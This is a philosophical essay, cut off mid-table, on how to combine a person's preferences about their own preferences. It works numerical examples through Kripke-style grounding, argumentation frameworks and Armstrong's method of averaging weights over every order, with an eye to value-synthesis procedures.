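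In 1984 the economist Winrich argued that ordinary smokers create a liar paradox for economics. Kavvos quotes the argument at length and finds it compelling. Winrich starts from completeness, the requirement that a person's preferences cover everything open to choice. He argues that they must then cover preferences too, since people partly choose what they want. The desire to smoke becomes an option alongside the act of smoking. A smoker who says "I dislike my desire to smoke" is therefore contradicting himself, at least in a theory that describes his preferences at a single moment, and Winrich calls him a "neoclassical liar".

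Economists had answered earlier critics by expanding the list of options, for example by adding other people's welfare to explain altruism. Winrich thought adding preferences themselves to the list would make the theory fail, and concluded that preference orderings do not exist.

One way to test this is to put the desire on the list and see whether a single ordering can still describe the smoker. There are four combinations of act and desire, and he might score them like this:

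| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Has the desire | 2 | 1 |
| Lacks the desire | 3 | 4 |

While the smoker has the desire to smoke, he prefers smoking to abstaining by 2 to 1. He would also prefer to lack the desire, whether he smokes or abstains. The four numbers rank the combinations of desire and action completely and transitively, so his preferences don't contradict each other. They conflict across levels, because he prefers to smoke but would rather not have the desire to. The same conflict was present when Jeffrey wrote out the two preferences separately.

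The smoker's remark also isn't paradoxical in the way the liar sentence is. He can dislike a desire and still have it, just as a sentence can truly describe itself as ugly. To resemble the liar sentence, he would need a desire that he has exactly when he doesn't have it.

Winrich's premise about completeness has a difficulty unrelated to smoking. Three options can be ordered in six ways without ties. Adding those six orderings to the list makes nine options, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways. No list of three or more options can contain all of its own orderings, and an argument of Georg Cantor's extends this to infinite lists. If completeness required such a list, nobody's preferences could be complete, but the usual definition requires only a view on every pair of options on the list. Sen's proposal meets that definition by ranking only the six orderings of the original three options.

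The smoker does pose a problem for a stronger assumption. According to the economist McPherson (1984), neoclassical theory treats a person as simply being their preference ordering and assumes that this ordering is single, stable and consistent. An ordering of actions alone would put smoking above abstaining and leave out the smoker's regret and any effort he may be making to change.

Economists have found less drastic responses than Winrich's. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling grants that such behaviour could cast suspicion on the whole foundation of neoclassical economics, whose theory of the consumer already leaves out infants and some others and would then have to leave out a large share of literate adults too. He would rather find out what is happening when people behave in "apparently contradictory" ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*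 (2024) traces economists' work on self-control to Schelling's "egonomics" of 1978, and notes that George based a theory of individual welfare on second-order preferences in 2001. Such a theory uses a smoker's dislike of his desire to smoke as information about what is good for him.

### Wanting to be badly off

A desire can produce a real contradiction when it is about how well one's own desires are doing. Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in "A Paradox for Some Theories of Welfare" (2007) that such theories break down for someone who wants to be badly off. (He is not the Bradley who defended simpler theories in philosophy.) A simple version of the argument has four premises:

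1. A person's welfare is the total strength of their satisfied desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones, and a person is badly off if it is below zero.
2. A person can desire to be badly off.
3. That desire is satisfied if the person is badly off, and frustrated otherwise.
4. Everyone either is badly off or is not, and nobody is both.

Suppose a man has a desire of strength 5 for an apple and a desire of strength 10 to be badly off, and he doesn't get the apple.

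| Suppose he is | Apple | Wish to be badly off | Welfare | So he is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly off | −5 | +10 | +5 | Not badly off |
| Not badly off | −5 | −10 | −15 | Badly off |

Giving him the apple doesn't help. His welfare would then be 15 if he were badly off and −5 if he were not.

The paradox arises only if someone's wish to be badly off is strong enough to reverse the balance of all his other desires. People often describe it as the paradox of someone whose strongest desire is to be badly off, but a strongest desire can still be outweighed by the others combined. Suppose he gets the apple and also has a friendship that he wanted with strength 8. His other desires now contribute 13, and frustrating the wish to be badly off leaves him at 3. He is disappointed that he is not badly off, but there is no contradiction.

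A defender of the theory might reject the second premise by saying that nobody really wants to be badly off. A man who hates himself may want pain, poverty or punishment, and if he gets them, he is well off according to the theory, which is odd but consistent. But it seems he could also want to be badly off in general, since he understands what that is and may think he deserves it.

Another reply is to leave desires about one's own welfare out of the calculation. This deals with the man and the apple, but the same contradiction can arise between two people who have no desires about their own welfare. Suppose a mother's only desire is for her son to be well off, and the son's only desire is for his mother to be badly off. If she is badly off, he has what he wants and is well off, so she has what she wants and is well off too. If she is not badly off, his desire is frustrated and he is badly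 off, so her desire is frustrated and she is badly off too. To block this case, the theory would have to exclude desires about other people's welfare as well, and a parent's desire for her child to be well off would then have no bearing on the parent's own welfare.

Bradford Skow defended the desire theory in "Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire" (2009). A promising defence is to let satisfaction come in degrees, so that the worse off the man is, the more fully he gets his wish. Suppose the wish to be badly off adds half a point to his welfare for each point he is below zero, and subtracts half a point for each point he is above. Without the apple, his welfare W must satisfy W = −5 − 0.5W, so W is about −3.3. He is somewhat badly off and slightly consoled by it. This is the equation for the wish for complexity with different numbers, and it has a solution however steeply the consolation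 rises. But if the man wants only to be below zero and doesn't care how far below, his wish is all or nothing and the contradiction returns.

In "Paradoxical Desires" (2019), Ethan Jerzak concludes that a paradoxical combination of desires leaves us three options: restrict what people are able to desire, give up plausible principles about when a desire is satisfied, or revise classical logic. He thinks that nothing justifies the restriction and that giving up the principles only leads to new paradoxes, so he revises the logic to allow some desires to be neither determinately satisfied nor determinately unsatisfied. This means rejecting the fourth premise of the argument above.

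That may be the right account of such desires, but it does little to help anyone who has to act on the man's behalf. A synthesis, however, can rank outcomes without determining how well off he is in each. His paradox would arise for the synthesis only if he also had a preference about it, such as wanting whatever it scores lowest or rejecting any result it computes.

### Rules that exempt themselves

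The man who was tired of second-guessing himself could avoid contradiction by wanting no *other* preference about his preferences to count. His critics will say that he is exempting this preference from a rule he applies to all the others. Adam Elga answered a similar objection in "How to Disagree about How to Disagree" (2010), where he defended such exemptions for views about disagreement.

According to conciliatory views, someone who disagrees with an equally competent person should move towards that person's opinion. But competent people also disagree about conciliatory views. Suppose Ann holds one and thinks there is a 30% chance of rain, while Ben, an equally good forecaster, says 90%. On her view, she should move to about 60%. But if she meets enough able philosophers who think people should stand their ground in a disagreement, her view also implies that she should move towards their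 position and eventually adopt it. On their position, she should stay at 30%. Because her view implies that she should replace it, it leads to two incompatible estimates, 60% and 30%.

Elga compares this to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but tells its readers to follow a rival magazine that recommends a different one. The comparison develops Lewis's argument that nobody can stably trust a method that rates a rival as more accurate. Elga concludes that a fundamental rule for forming opinions must not recommend its own rejection, so Ann should be conciliatory about everything except her conciliatory view.

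This looks like special pleading, since Ann gives way on every subject except the one where doing so would mean abandoning the theory. Elga replies that every fundamental rule needs this exemption to be coherent, including the rule that people should stand their ground.

I think the reply rebuts the charge of favouritism. But an astrologer can use the same argument to exempt astrology from astrological criticism, so a rule's exemption is no evidence that the rule is correct. Ann could also avoid the conflicting advice by giving up her conciliatory view.

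Elga's argument applies to fundamental rules, and most preferences are not fundamental. The preference for complexity is one of many considerations weighed in a synthesis. When it lowers its own weight from 0.4 to 0.267, nobody receives conflicting advice, so coherence doesn't require exempting the preference from applying to itself. If anything needs such an exemption, it is the synthesis procedure, because it determines the final result.

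The man's rule is closer to Ann's case, because it is meant to settle which preferences count at all. Whether his exemption is arbitrary depends on why he holds the rule. If he has found that second-guessing makes him miserable, the exemption makes sense, because this one rule ends the second-guessing. But if he holds it because he thinks nobody can know what they would like to want, the exemption is arbitrary, because that reason is an equally strong objection to his own rule.

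Armstrong's ban on self-endorsement avoids favouritism in another way, by not applying any preference to itself. The wish for simplicity then loses its bonus, and the wish for complexity escapes its penalty. But longer loops remain, and they can be contradictory even when no preference in them refers to itself. Suppose a man accepts three pieces of advice about whom to ignore on the question of what he should want: his father says to ignore priests, his priest says to ignore therapists, and his therapist says to ignore his father. If his father's advice counts, the priest's doesn't, so the therapist's does, and it rules out his father's. If his father's advice doesn't count, the priest's does, so the therapist's doesn't, and nothing rules out his father's.

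### Ranking cycles and Gödel's theorem

The three pieces of advice form a cycle, much like the one where the coast beat the mountains, the mountains beat the city and the city beat the coast. A recent result connects such cycles to self-reference in logic through two famous theorems.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. Suppose a rule works for every possible set of rankings, respects any strict preference that everyone shares, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that such a rule must have a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail. In his first incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel proved, roughly, that no consistent theory of arithmetic with a definite list of axioms can prove or disprove every arithmetical statement.

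Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, put both theorems into one framework, which they call a self-reference system. It has four parts:

| Part | In arithmetic | In voting |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions | Formulas | Sets of ballots |
| Constants | Numbers | Rankings, plus a symbol for a complete cycle |
| Encoding | Gives each formula a code number | Turns a set of ballots into an outcome |
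| Application | Puts a number into a formula | Combines a ranking with a ballot |

Self-reference arises when one applies an expression to its own code. In arithmetic, this leads to Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that the theory can't prove that sentence. In voting, self-reference means that a ballot depends on the outcome of the election it helps decide.

For voting, they prove that any rule without a dictator that meets Arrow's conditions on shared preferences and pairs produces a complete cycle for at least two directly opposed sets of ballots. The man choosing a holiday is an example if we treat cost, quiet and food as three voters. If a second man reverses all his rankings, majority voting gives him a cycle too, in the opposite direction. If "better than" is transitive, each cycle implies that every place is better than every other place, and better than itself. The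 framework therefore gives both men the same outcome, although they disagree on every ranking.

Livson and Prokopenko prove that no expression in such a system can reliably identify, from the outcomes alone, which sets of ballots contradict each other. In arithmetic, the corresponding expression is the formula for "this statement is provable", and they show that it can't respect contradictions if the theory is complete. This is the formal link between the two theorems.

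The analogy has limits, one of which they point out. A fixed point in arithmetic, such as Gödel's sentence, makes the theory incomplete. In their main voting example, a fixed point instead goes with the absence of cycles. The fixed point there is a ballot that never changes when combined with the outcome. A voter's ballot has this property if and only if that voter is a dictator, and having a dictator prevents cycles.

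They also use "self-reference" to cover more than reference loops, calling a ranking cycle self-referential because it ranks an option above itself. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that preferences that refer to each other in a circle must produce a ranking cycle, or that removing ranking cycles would untangle the advice of the father, the priest and the therapist.

To cover meta-preferences, the framework would need ballots that could refer to other ballots, for example to give quiet less weight than cost. Livson and Prokopenko suggest extending their work to Nash equilibria and to theories of self-reproduction, but they don't discuss preferences about preferences. Their ballots contain only rankings, with no weights. Weights that depend on one another have consistent values only if equations such as w = b − kw have a solution, and neither Arrow's theorem nor Gödel's determines whether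 they do.

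## Sorting preferences into levels, or leaving circular ones undecided

A designer can avoid such equations by forbidding circular references. Armstrong's 2019 agenda does this for standard meta-preferences by requiring an order in which each refers only to those below it.

The agenda doesn't say how to find the order, but a simple rule will do. Preferences about anything other than preferences go on level 1, and every meta-preference goes one level above the highest preference it refers to. The procedure then runs from the top down:

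1. Take the preferences on the top level at the weights the person gives them.
2. Combine them, by adding up how much they raise or lower each preference below.
3. Adjust the weights below accordingly.
4. Move down a level and repeat with the adjusted weights. When only level 1 is left, its preferences go into the ordinary weighted sum.

Suppose a man chooses each evening between practising the piano and watching television. He wants to be more disciplined, but he also wants to go easier on himself. His admiration for discipline comes from his father, and he wants the ideals he got from his father to count for less.

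| Level | Preference | Starting weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | My father's ideals should count for less | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | I want to be more disciplined | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | I want to go easier on myself | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | Practise the piano | 45 | 55 |
| 1 | Watch television | 60 | 60 |

The wish about his father's ideals endorses the wish for discipline at −0.4, so it takes 25 × 0.4 = 10 points off the wish for discipline, leaving 20. The wish for discipline endorses the piano at 0.5 and television at −0.2, which adds 10 points to the piano and takes 4 off television. The wish to go easier on himself endorses television at 0.2, which restores the 4 points. Television wins 60 to 55.

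Without the wish on level 3, discipline would keep its 30 points and the piano would win by 60 to 58. If that wish had a weight of only 5, it would take 2 points off discipline, and the piano would still win, by 59 to 58.4. A higher level therefore doesn't automatically overrule a lower one. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person.

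The procedure always finishes, because it visits each level once and nothing on a lower level can change a higher one. It passes the first test for any preferences that fit into levels, which excludes those that form a reference loop.

### Two preferences that each belong above the other

The woman in the earlier example wishes to give more weight to her religion and more weight to her upbringing, and each wish raises the weight of the other. Each wish would have to be one level above the other, which is impossible. A designer can still impose an order by ignoring one wish's reference to the other.

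Suppose each wish has weight 30 and endorses the other at 0.5. One Sunday she must choose between a fast, which she took up as an adult for religious reasons, and the family lunch she grew up with. The fast and the lunch each have weight 40. The religious wish endorses the fast and the wish about her upbringing endorses the lunch, both at 0.4.

| What the designer does | Religious wish | Upbringing wish | Fast | Lunch |
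|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts upbringing on top | 45 | 30 | 58 | 52 |
| Puts religion on top | 30 | 45 | 52 | 58 |
| Puts both on one level | 30 | 30 | 52 | 52 |

The wish on the higher level ends up weaker, because it strengthens the other wish but isn't strengthened in return. Nothing in the woman's preferences favours either order, yet the order decides whether she eats. One of her wishes gains 15 points that the other could equally well have had, which is the kind of artificial boost the second test rules out. Putting both wishes on one level treats them alike, but it discards two of her views about which preferences matter.

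Levels also limit how much a single preference can cover. "All my preferences should be simple" applies to itself, so it doesn't fit on any level. The woman would have to replace it with separate preferences, one on level 2 about the preferences on level 1, one on level 3 about those on level 2, and so on. The logician Alfred Tarski treated truth this way in the 1930s. In his hierarchy of languages, the word "true" in each language applies only to sentences of the languages below it, so nobody can state the liar sentence.

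Kripke objected in 1975 that speakers often can't know which level they need. In one of his examples, someone who says that most of what Richard Nixon said about the Watergate scandal is false must choose a level above all of Nixon's statements on the subject, including ones they have never heard. In another, Nixon's counsel John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. No choice of levels lets each statement cover the other.

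Preferences about where one's preferences came from raise the same difficulty. Suppose a woman wants the preferences she picked up at university to count for less. She can't assign this wish to a level until she has traced where all her other meta-preferences came from. If she picked up the wish itself at university, she can't assign it to any level, because it applies to itself.

### Adding levels without end

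A reader of Armstrong's 2018 post suggested keeping the levels but removing the top one. Each level would hold its own copy of the person's values about values, and a copy could endorse or oppose only values on the level directly below. With any fixed number of levels, every value at the bottom has exactly one weight. Its true weight would be the number this weight approaches as the number of levels grows.

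The reader pointed out that n levels are equivalent to n rounds of applying all the values to one another. Each added level therefore moves the wish for simplicity one step from 0.4 towards the same limit of 0.8, just as each round did before.

So sorting preferences into levels limits the wish's self-reinforcement only when there are few levels. With two levels, the wish gains half of its eventual bonus, and with five it gains nearly all of it. An endless hierarchy does no better on the second test than the loop it replaces.

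It would do worse if copies could affect levels further down. Suppose each copy added half its weight to every copy below it. From the top down, the weights would be 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.35, and they would keep growing by half at each level without limit, because the same support would be counted again through every level above.

The proposal is more useful for contradictions. With "Count this preference only if it is not counted", the top copy counts because there is nothing above it, the copy below it doesn't, the next one down does, and so on. The bottom copy counts when the number of levels is odd and doesn't when it is even, so the result never converges as levels are added. The reader thought this failure to converge might be a way of handling contradictory self-reference. It also occurs in the case of the man whose father, priest and therapist each told him to ignore another of the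 three. All three pieces of advice count on the top level, none counts on the next, and all three count again on the one after that.

But alternation shows only that the hierarchy won't reach an answer, and a consistent one may still exist. Suppose there is no therapist, and the father and the priest tell the man to ignore each other. He has two consistent options, which are to heed his father or to heed his priest. The hierarchy reaches neither, because it starts with both pieces of advice counting, moves to neither counting, and then goes back to both. The wish for complexity would also make it alternate when k is 1, even though a consistent answer exists. In the example of the father and the priest, the man also still needs to know whose advice to follow.

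### The authority of the top level

If a hierarchy has a top level, nothing adjusts the weights of the preferences at the top. The man with the piano may have picked up his suspicion of his father's ideals from a fashionable book. A level 4 preference for discounting fashionable ideas would correct for that, but there would then be no higher preference to correct the one on level 4.

The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related objection to Frankfurt in 1975. Frankfurt had held that people identify with a desire when they have a second-order desire for it to move them to act. Watson pointed out that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict doesn't settle which desire should prevail. Someone may not care which of their second-order desires prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which first-order desire does. The same can happen at every higher order.

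Frankfurt had anticipated this and thought the series could end when a person commits decisively to one of their desires, since the commitment leaves no further question to ask at any order. Watson found this arbitrary if it meant only that the person refuses to go on asking. He also argued that if decisive commitment is what matters, a person can commit directly to a course of action without needing higher-order desires.

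Watson proposed looking at where a want comes from instead of its level. A person's values, in his sense, are the principles and ends that they would say, in a calm moment, make up a good and defensible life. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may still be reluctant to divorce after they stop seeing any reason to stay married. This reluctance is not one of their values, and a second-order desire supporting it wouldn't make it one. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that unless Watson explains what makes such values rational, he has only moved the infinite regress from desires to values.

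Watson's objection weakens Armstrong's procedure less than it weakens Frankfurt's theory, because Armstrong doesn't claim that higher preferences are more truly a person's own. Higher preferences enter the synthesis with weights like any others, which is roughly how Watson thought of them. The remaining objection is that the procedure is unfair, since the wish on level 3 escapes correction only because of its position.

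The philosopher Keith Lehrer tried to end the regress with a loop. On his account, a person can prefer to have the whole structure of preferences that she has. This preference is part of the structure, so it applies to itself, and she doesn't need a further preference to endorse it.

Whether such a loop is harmless depends on how it changes the weights. If it raises all of them by a tenth, television beats the piano by 66 to 60.5 instead of 60 to 55, and no comparison comes out differently. The loop is then harmless, but it also has no effect on the synthesis. If it adds the same number of points to every preference, it favours many small concerns over a few large ones. For example, three concerns of weight 20 together lose to one of weight 65, by 60 to 65, but win by 90 to 75 if each of the four gains 10 points. Someone who says she is content with her preferences as they are presumably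 doesn't want that shift.

Lehrer's own question was whether a person's preferences are really hers. For that question the loop has some content, because some people lack a preference of this kind. The unhappy smoker, for example, doesn't prefer the whole structure of preferences he has. But a hypnotist who implants a set of preferences could also implant satisfaction with the set. Lehrer therefore also requires that a person have her preferences *because* she prefers to have them. This added condition may exclude the hypnotist's victim, whom the loop alone would not exclude.

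### Letting some preferences go without a verdict

Kripke criticised Tarski's levels. He also described a way to let sentences refer to themselves, though it leaves some of them neither true nor false.

The construction starts with every sentence about truth undecided. Ordinary facts settle "Snow is white". In the next round "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true, and in the round after that, so does the sentence that calls this one true. A sentence of the form "A or B" becomes true as soon as one half is true, even if the other half is still undecided. Later rounds never reverse earlier ones, so the set of decided sentences can only grow. Eventually a round adds nothing, although in a language with infinitely many sentences this may take infinitely many rounds. The result is a fixed point, and Kripke called the sentences that have a truth value there "grounded".

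The liar sentence and "This sentence is true" both stay undecided, because each could be settled only if it already had been. Kripke could still distinguish them, because someone may assume that "This sentence is true" is true, or that it is false, and reach other consistent fixed points, while no fixed point gives the liar sentence a value.

The same method works for preferences that object to one another. It needs two rules:

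- A preference counts once the procedure has ruled out every preference that objects to it. If nothing objects to it, it counts from the start.
- The procedure rules out a preference once a preference that already counts objects to it.

It applies these rules repeatedly until nothing changes, and whatever remains is undecided. This is also a standard method in the theory of argumentation founded by Phan Minh Dung, which studies sets of arguments that attack one another. *AFRA* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) explains that the method starts with no accepted arguments and builds up a set called the grounded extension, and that every such system of arguments has exactly one.

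For the man with three advisers, the procedure never gets started. Each piece of advice faces an objection, and the procedure hasn't yet ruled out any of the objectors, so all three stay undecided. But suppose he remembers that his grandmother also told him to ignore therapists, and that nobody has ever told him to ignore his grandmother:

| Round | What the procedure settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | The grandmother's advice counts, because nobody objects to it |
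| 2 | It rules out the therapist's advice |
| 3 | The father's advice counts, because its only objector is out |
| 4 | It rules out the priest's advice |

The advice of the father, the priest and the therapist still forms a circle, but the circle is now harmless. Kripke's method uses the circle, which a system of levels would have had to break somewhere.

The method works less well for a man who is tired of second-guessing himself and says, "No preference about my preferences should count." His wish is itself a preference about his preferences, so it applies to itself and remains undecided. It also applies to all his other meta-preferences, so they remain undecided as long as it does, however little he meant by the remark. A preference for ignoring the wish doesn't help, since the wish applies to that preference too.

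An obvious repair is to let an objection succeed only if it is strong enough. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) describes a common way to do this, which uses a ranking of the arguments to determine which attacks between them succeed as defeats. If the man's remark has weight 1 and his wish for discipline has weight 30, the remark does not suspend the wish. But someone must supply the ranking beforehand, and meta-preferences are partly preferences about what that ranking should be.

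### Priorities that rules can establish

Some systems of logic derive the ranking from the rules themselves. In *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* (1996), the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka named rules so that other rules could conclude that one named rule takes priority over another. Each rule allows a conclusion unless something else holds.

In his main example, a woman has a security interest in a ship, meaning the ship is collateral for a debt. She wants to know whether that interest is perfected, or protected against other claimants. She has possession of the ship, which is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law in the example. But the federal Ship Mortgage Act requires a financing statement, which she hasn't filed. Lawyers have two principles for resolving such conflicts. One gives priority to the newer law, which is the Code,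 and the other to the law with higher authority, which is the Act.

The two principles block each other, so Brewka's procedure reaches no conclusion about which law prevails or whether the interest is perfected. If someone adds that the principle of higher authority takes priority over the principle of newness in this case, the procedure derives in the next round that the Act takes priority over the Code, and in the round after that, that her interest is not perfected.

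Like Kripke's construction, the procedure starts with nothing established and builds up in rounds. In each round, it finds what could still be true given what it has already established. It then accepts a rule only if none of these possibilities would trigger the rule's exceptions. This check can ignore a rival rule if the procedure has already established that the rival has lower priority and would be defeated.

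Brewka also considers two rules that each conclude that the other should have priority. In his 1994 system, such a pair could leave a consistent set of rules with no acceptable set of conclusions. In his 1996 system, the pair just produces no conclusion. Under the 1996 definitions, two rules that each conclude that they themselves should have priority also produce no conclusion, because each one's conclusion triggers the exception to the other. This is the right result on the second test, since neither rule gains anything from its own conclusion.

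In the method Brewka started from, two conflicting rules about whether a penguin called Tweety can fly could block every tentative conclusion in the system, including those that had nothing to do with birds. He revised the method so that the deadlock affects only conclusions about Tweety. This would protect the tired man's views on subjects his remark doesn't mention, but not his other meta-preferences, because the remark is about them.

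The drawback is that the procedure sometimes leaves a conflict undecided when a person's priorities seem clear. Imagine four advisers, Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan, each of whom says to ignore the next, with Dan saying to ignore Ann. A consistent person could heed either Ann and Carol or Bill and Dan. Brewka shows that with four rules in such a ring, the procedure fails to choose the first pair even when the stated priorities rank both of its members above both members of the other. This happens because the procedure evaluates rules one at a time, and Ann's advice to ignore Bill doesn't rule out Dan's advice to ignore Ann. Comparing whole groups of rules would solve this, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of rules. Brewka chose to keep a method whose running time grows at most with the cube of the number of rules.

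Sanjay Modgil applied the same idea to Dung's arguments. In *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009), he notes that information about preferences is often uncertain and disputed, so people argue about it too. He therefore allowed an argument to attack an attack. In one of his examples, the BBC forecasts sunshine for London and CNN forecasts rain, so the arguments for a dry day and a wet day attack each other. Someone adds that the BBC is more trustworthy. Modgil represents this as an attack on the wet argument's attack on the dry one, since it doesn't refute CNN's forecast. Someone else answers that CNN's forecasts have been statistically more accurate, which attacks the dry argument's attack on the wet one. Finally, someone argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. CNN is therefore preferred, and the argument for rain stands.

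A companion paper, Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, applies the approach to values and describes how an ordering of values can emerge from argument about them. This is close to what a synthesis needs, but the ordering has no weights.

### Preferences that shield themselves

Modgil's framework allows an argument to attack an attack on itself, and people do hold preferences of this form. Suppose a man likes to spend Saturdays with his friends. He also holds that work comes before friends, and that concerns about his health should not count against his work. But he thinks that work that damages his health should not come first. His health preference attacks his work preference, and his work preference attacks both his preference for seeing friends and the health preference's attack. Nothing attacks the health preference itself.

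This case has the same structure as an example that Baroni and colleagues take from Modgil. Modgil's procedure starts from nothing and accepts the health preference. In the next round, that preference removes the work preference, so the man sees his friends. In Baroni and colleagues' own system, an argument can attack any attack, including an attack on an attack. There the procedure accepts the health preference and stops. The objection to the work preference succeeds only if the work preference hasn't disabled it, and the work preference can disable it only if the objection fails, so both work and friends stay undecided.

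On the second test, Modgil's answer is better. His system gives the work preference no advantage for its clause about health, whereas in the other system the clause saves the preference from rejection and leaves undecided what the man should do on Saturdays. Under that system, anyone could stall criticism of a favourite preference by adding that the criticism doesn't count.

But Modgil's answer has a drawback. His framework also recognises a second defensible position, in which the man keeps both the health and work preferences and gives up his friends. A cautious procedure should accept only what all the defensible positions have in common, and here it accepts something that one of them rejects. Baroni and colleagues use the example to show that a relation in Dung's theory fails in Modgil's.

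In Modgil's framework, accepting more arguments can undermine those already accepted, because a new argument may disable an attack that an old one relied on. This doesn't happen if the arguments are sorted into levels and can disable attacks only on the level below. Modgil and Prakken adopt this restriction in *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* and report that it suffices for many applications. They add that even without it, starting with no accepted arguments and building up still leads to a fixed point. Levels therefore aren't needed to get an answer, though they make it easier to trust.

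### What to do with the undecided

For a finite set of preferences, a procedure that leaves some undecided always finishes. It never alternates and never requires a preference both to count and not to count, so it passes the first test as it stands. But a synthesis has to give every preference some influence or none, so undecided preferences need a default, and the natural one is none. For "Count this preference only if it is not counted", that means leaving it out. A designer could have done that anyway, but the procedure provides a general reason for it, so the designer needn't make an exception for one awkward case.

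Someone could then hold the preference "Count this if the procedure would otherwise leave it undecided." If preferences may refer to the default, this one creates a new contradiction, because leaving it undecided would be a reason to count it, and counting it would remove the reason. To prevent this, the designer has to bar every preference from referring to the default, which amounts to adding a level on top. Kripke acknowledged a similar limit. One has to step outside the language he constructed to say that the liar sentence is not true, and he remarked that the ghost of Tarski's hierarchy was still present.

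The two remedies err in opposite directions on the second test. Imposed levels can give one of two matching preferences an unjustified boost, as with the fast and the lunch. Leaving preferences undecided avoids this, but then a preference that counts against itself can leave others undecided too. The first problem is probably more common, because many people hold values that support one another, such as those of their family and their religion, while few would insist that none of their views about their own preferences should ever count. Most people who say something like that mean they would like to think about their preferences less.

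A designer can combine the remedies and limit both problems by gathering all the preferences that refer to one another in a circle into one group, then sorting the groups into levels. This is always possible, because two groups that referred to each other would already be one group. The woman's religious wish and her wish about her upbringing then sit together on level 2, above the fast and the lunch, and nobody has to decide which is higher. Neither wish objects to the other, so both count. But if one starts at 30 and the other at 35, the choice between fasting and lunch depends on how much each adds to the other, and grouping them doesn't settle how much that is.

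## Calculating weights when preferences refer in a circle

Suppose the woman's religious wish starts at 30 and her upbringing wish at 35, and each still endorses the other at 0.5. The religious wish adds 15 to the upbringing wish, raising it to 50. But an upbringing wish of 50 adds 25 to the religious wish, raising it to 55, so the upbringing wish should be higher than 50 too. A designer can break this circle at some point and try to correct for the arbitrary choice of where, or can look for two weights that are consistent with each other.

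### Averaging over every order

Armstrong cut the circle. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he mentioned more refined tools for circular reasoning but defined a cruder method that he thought would do:

1. Set every preference's endorsement of itself to zero.
2. Put the preferences in some order, and give the first its starting weight.
3. Give each later preference its starting weight plus whatever the preferences before it add or subtract. Each of them contributes its own adjusted weight times its endorsement. If the result is below zero, use zero.
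4. Do this for every possible order and take the average.

If the religious wish comes first, the woman's weights are 30 for religion and 50 for upbringing. If the upbringing wish comes first, they are 47.5 and 35. The averages are 38.75 for religion and 42.5 for upbringing. The fast and the family lunch both start at 40 as before, so lunch scores higher, 57 to 55.5. Averaging the two orders avoids having to decide which wish should come first.

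The method also works for preferences that oppose each other. Suppose a man wants to be more ambitious, with weight 0.6, and more content with what he has, with weight 0.4. Ambition endorses contentment at −0.5, and contentment endorses ambition at −1. If ambition comes first, its weight stays at 0.6 and contentment's falls by 0.3 to 0.1. If contentment comes first, its weight stays at 0.4 and ambition's falls by 0.4 to 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives ambition a weight of 0.4 and contentment 0.25.

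Armstrong's method always passes the first test, because any finite set of preferences has finitely many orders and each order gives exactly one set of weights. It gives an answer even for the man with the father, the priest and the therapist. If each piece of advice has weight 1 and endorses its target at −1, two of the three keep their weight in every order, so the average weight of each of the three is 2/3.

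It does fairly well on the second test too. A preference appears only once in each order, so nothing it gives to others can come back to it. The religious wish gains 8.75 points, all from a separate preference, the woman's concern for her upbringing.

The drawback is that the method weakens references that are not circular. "Short-term values are less important" should take 20 points off the liking for bacon. But in half of all orders the liking for bacon comes first and loses nothing, so on average it loses only 10. An influence that passes through a third preference is weakened more, because all three have to come in the right order, which happens in one order out of six. With four in a chain, it is one out of 24.

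Averaging over every order can reverse a decision even when the preferences contain no circle that would require it. One example is the man choosing between the piano and television, if we leave out his wish to discount his father's ideals. When his preferences are sorted into levels, the piano wins by 60 to 58. Averaging over every order halves what discipline adds to the piano, and television wins by 59 to 52.5.

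A designer who has sorted circular groups into levels can avoid this by averaging only within each group. The comparison between the fast and the lunch used this method, since it switched only the order of the two wishes. References within the group still lose half their effect.

Grouping also saves work. Ten preferences have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion, but if only three of the ten form a circle, there are six orders to try. For larger circles, a computer can try a random sample of orders. If a preference's weight stays between 0 and 100 in every order, the average over 10,000 random orders will typically be within half a point of the true average. That is precise enough to tell whether the lunch or the fast has more weight if the two wishes are part of a large circle, though different runs could rank two preferences differently if their weights are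 closer.

A person's preferences don't require that every order count equally or that the orders be combined by averaging. Someone could instead give each wish the weight it has when it comes last, after the other has taken effect. The woman's wishes would then weigh 47.5 and 50, because the order in which a wish comes first and gains nothing would no longer reduce its weight. The ambitious man's wishes would weigh only 0.2 and 0.1, because each would be reduced by the other at full strength. Armstrong doesn't argue that averaging is better than such alternatives, and he tells readers who don't care for the mathematics that they can skip it because it contains "no real insight".

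### Solving for all the weights at once

The averaged weights have another oddity. If the man's ambition has weight 0.4, it should lower contentment from its starting weight of 0.4 to 0.2, but averaging gives 0.25. Applying the two wishes once more would give different weights.

To find weights that stay put, write x for the final weight of ambition and y for that of contentment:

x = 0.6 − y

y = 0.4 − 0.5x

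The only solution is x = 0.4 and y = 0.2. Ambition gets the same weight as before, but only because both methods happen to subtract 0.2 from it. Averaging subtracts half of contentment's starting weight of 0.4, while solving the equations subtracts all of contentment's final weight of 0.2.

The two methods differ more in other cases:

| Starting weights | Endorsements of each other | Averaging | Solving, with no weight below zero |
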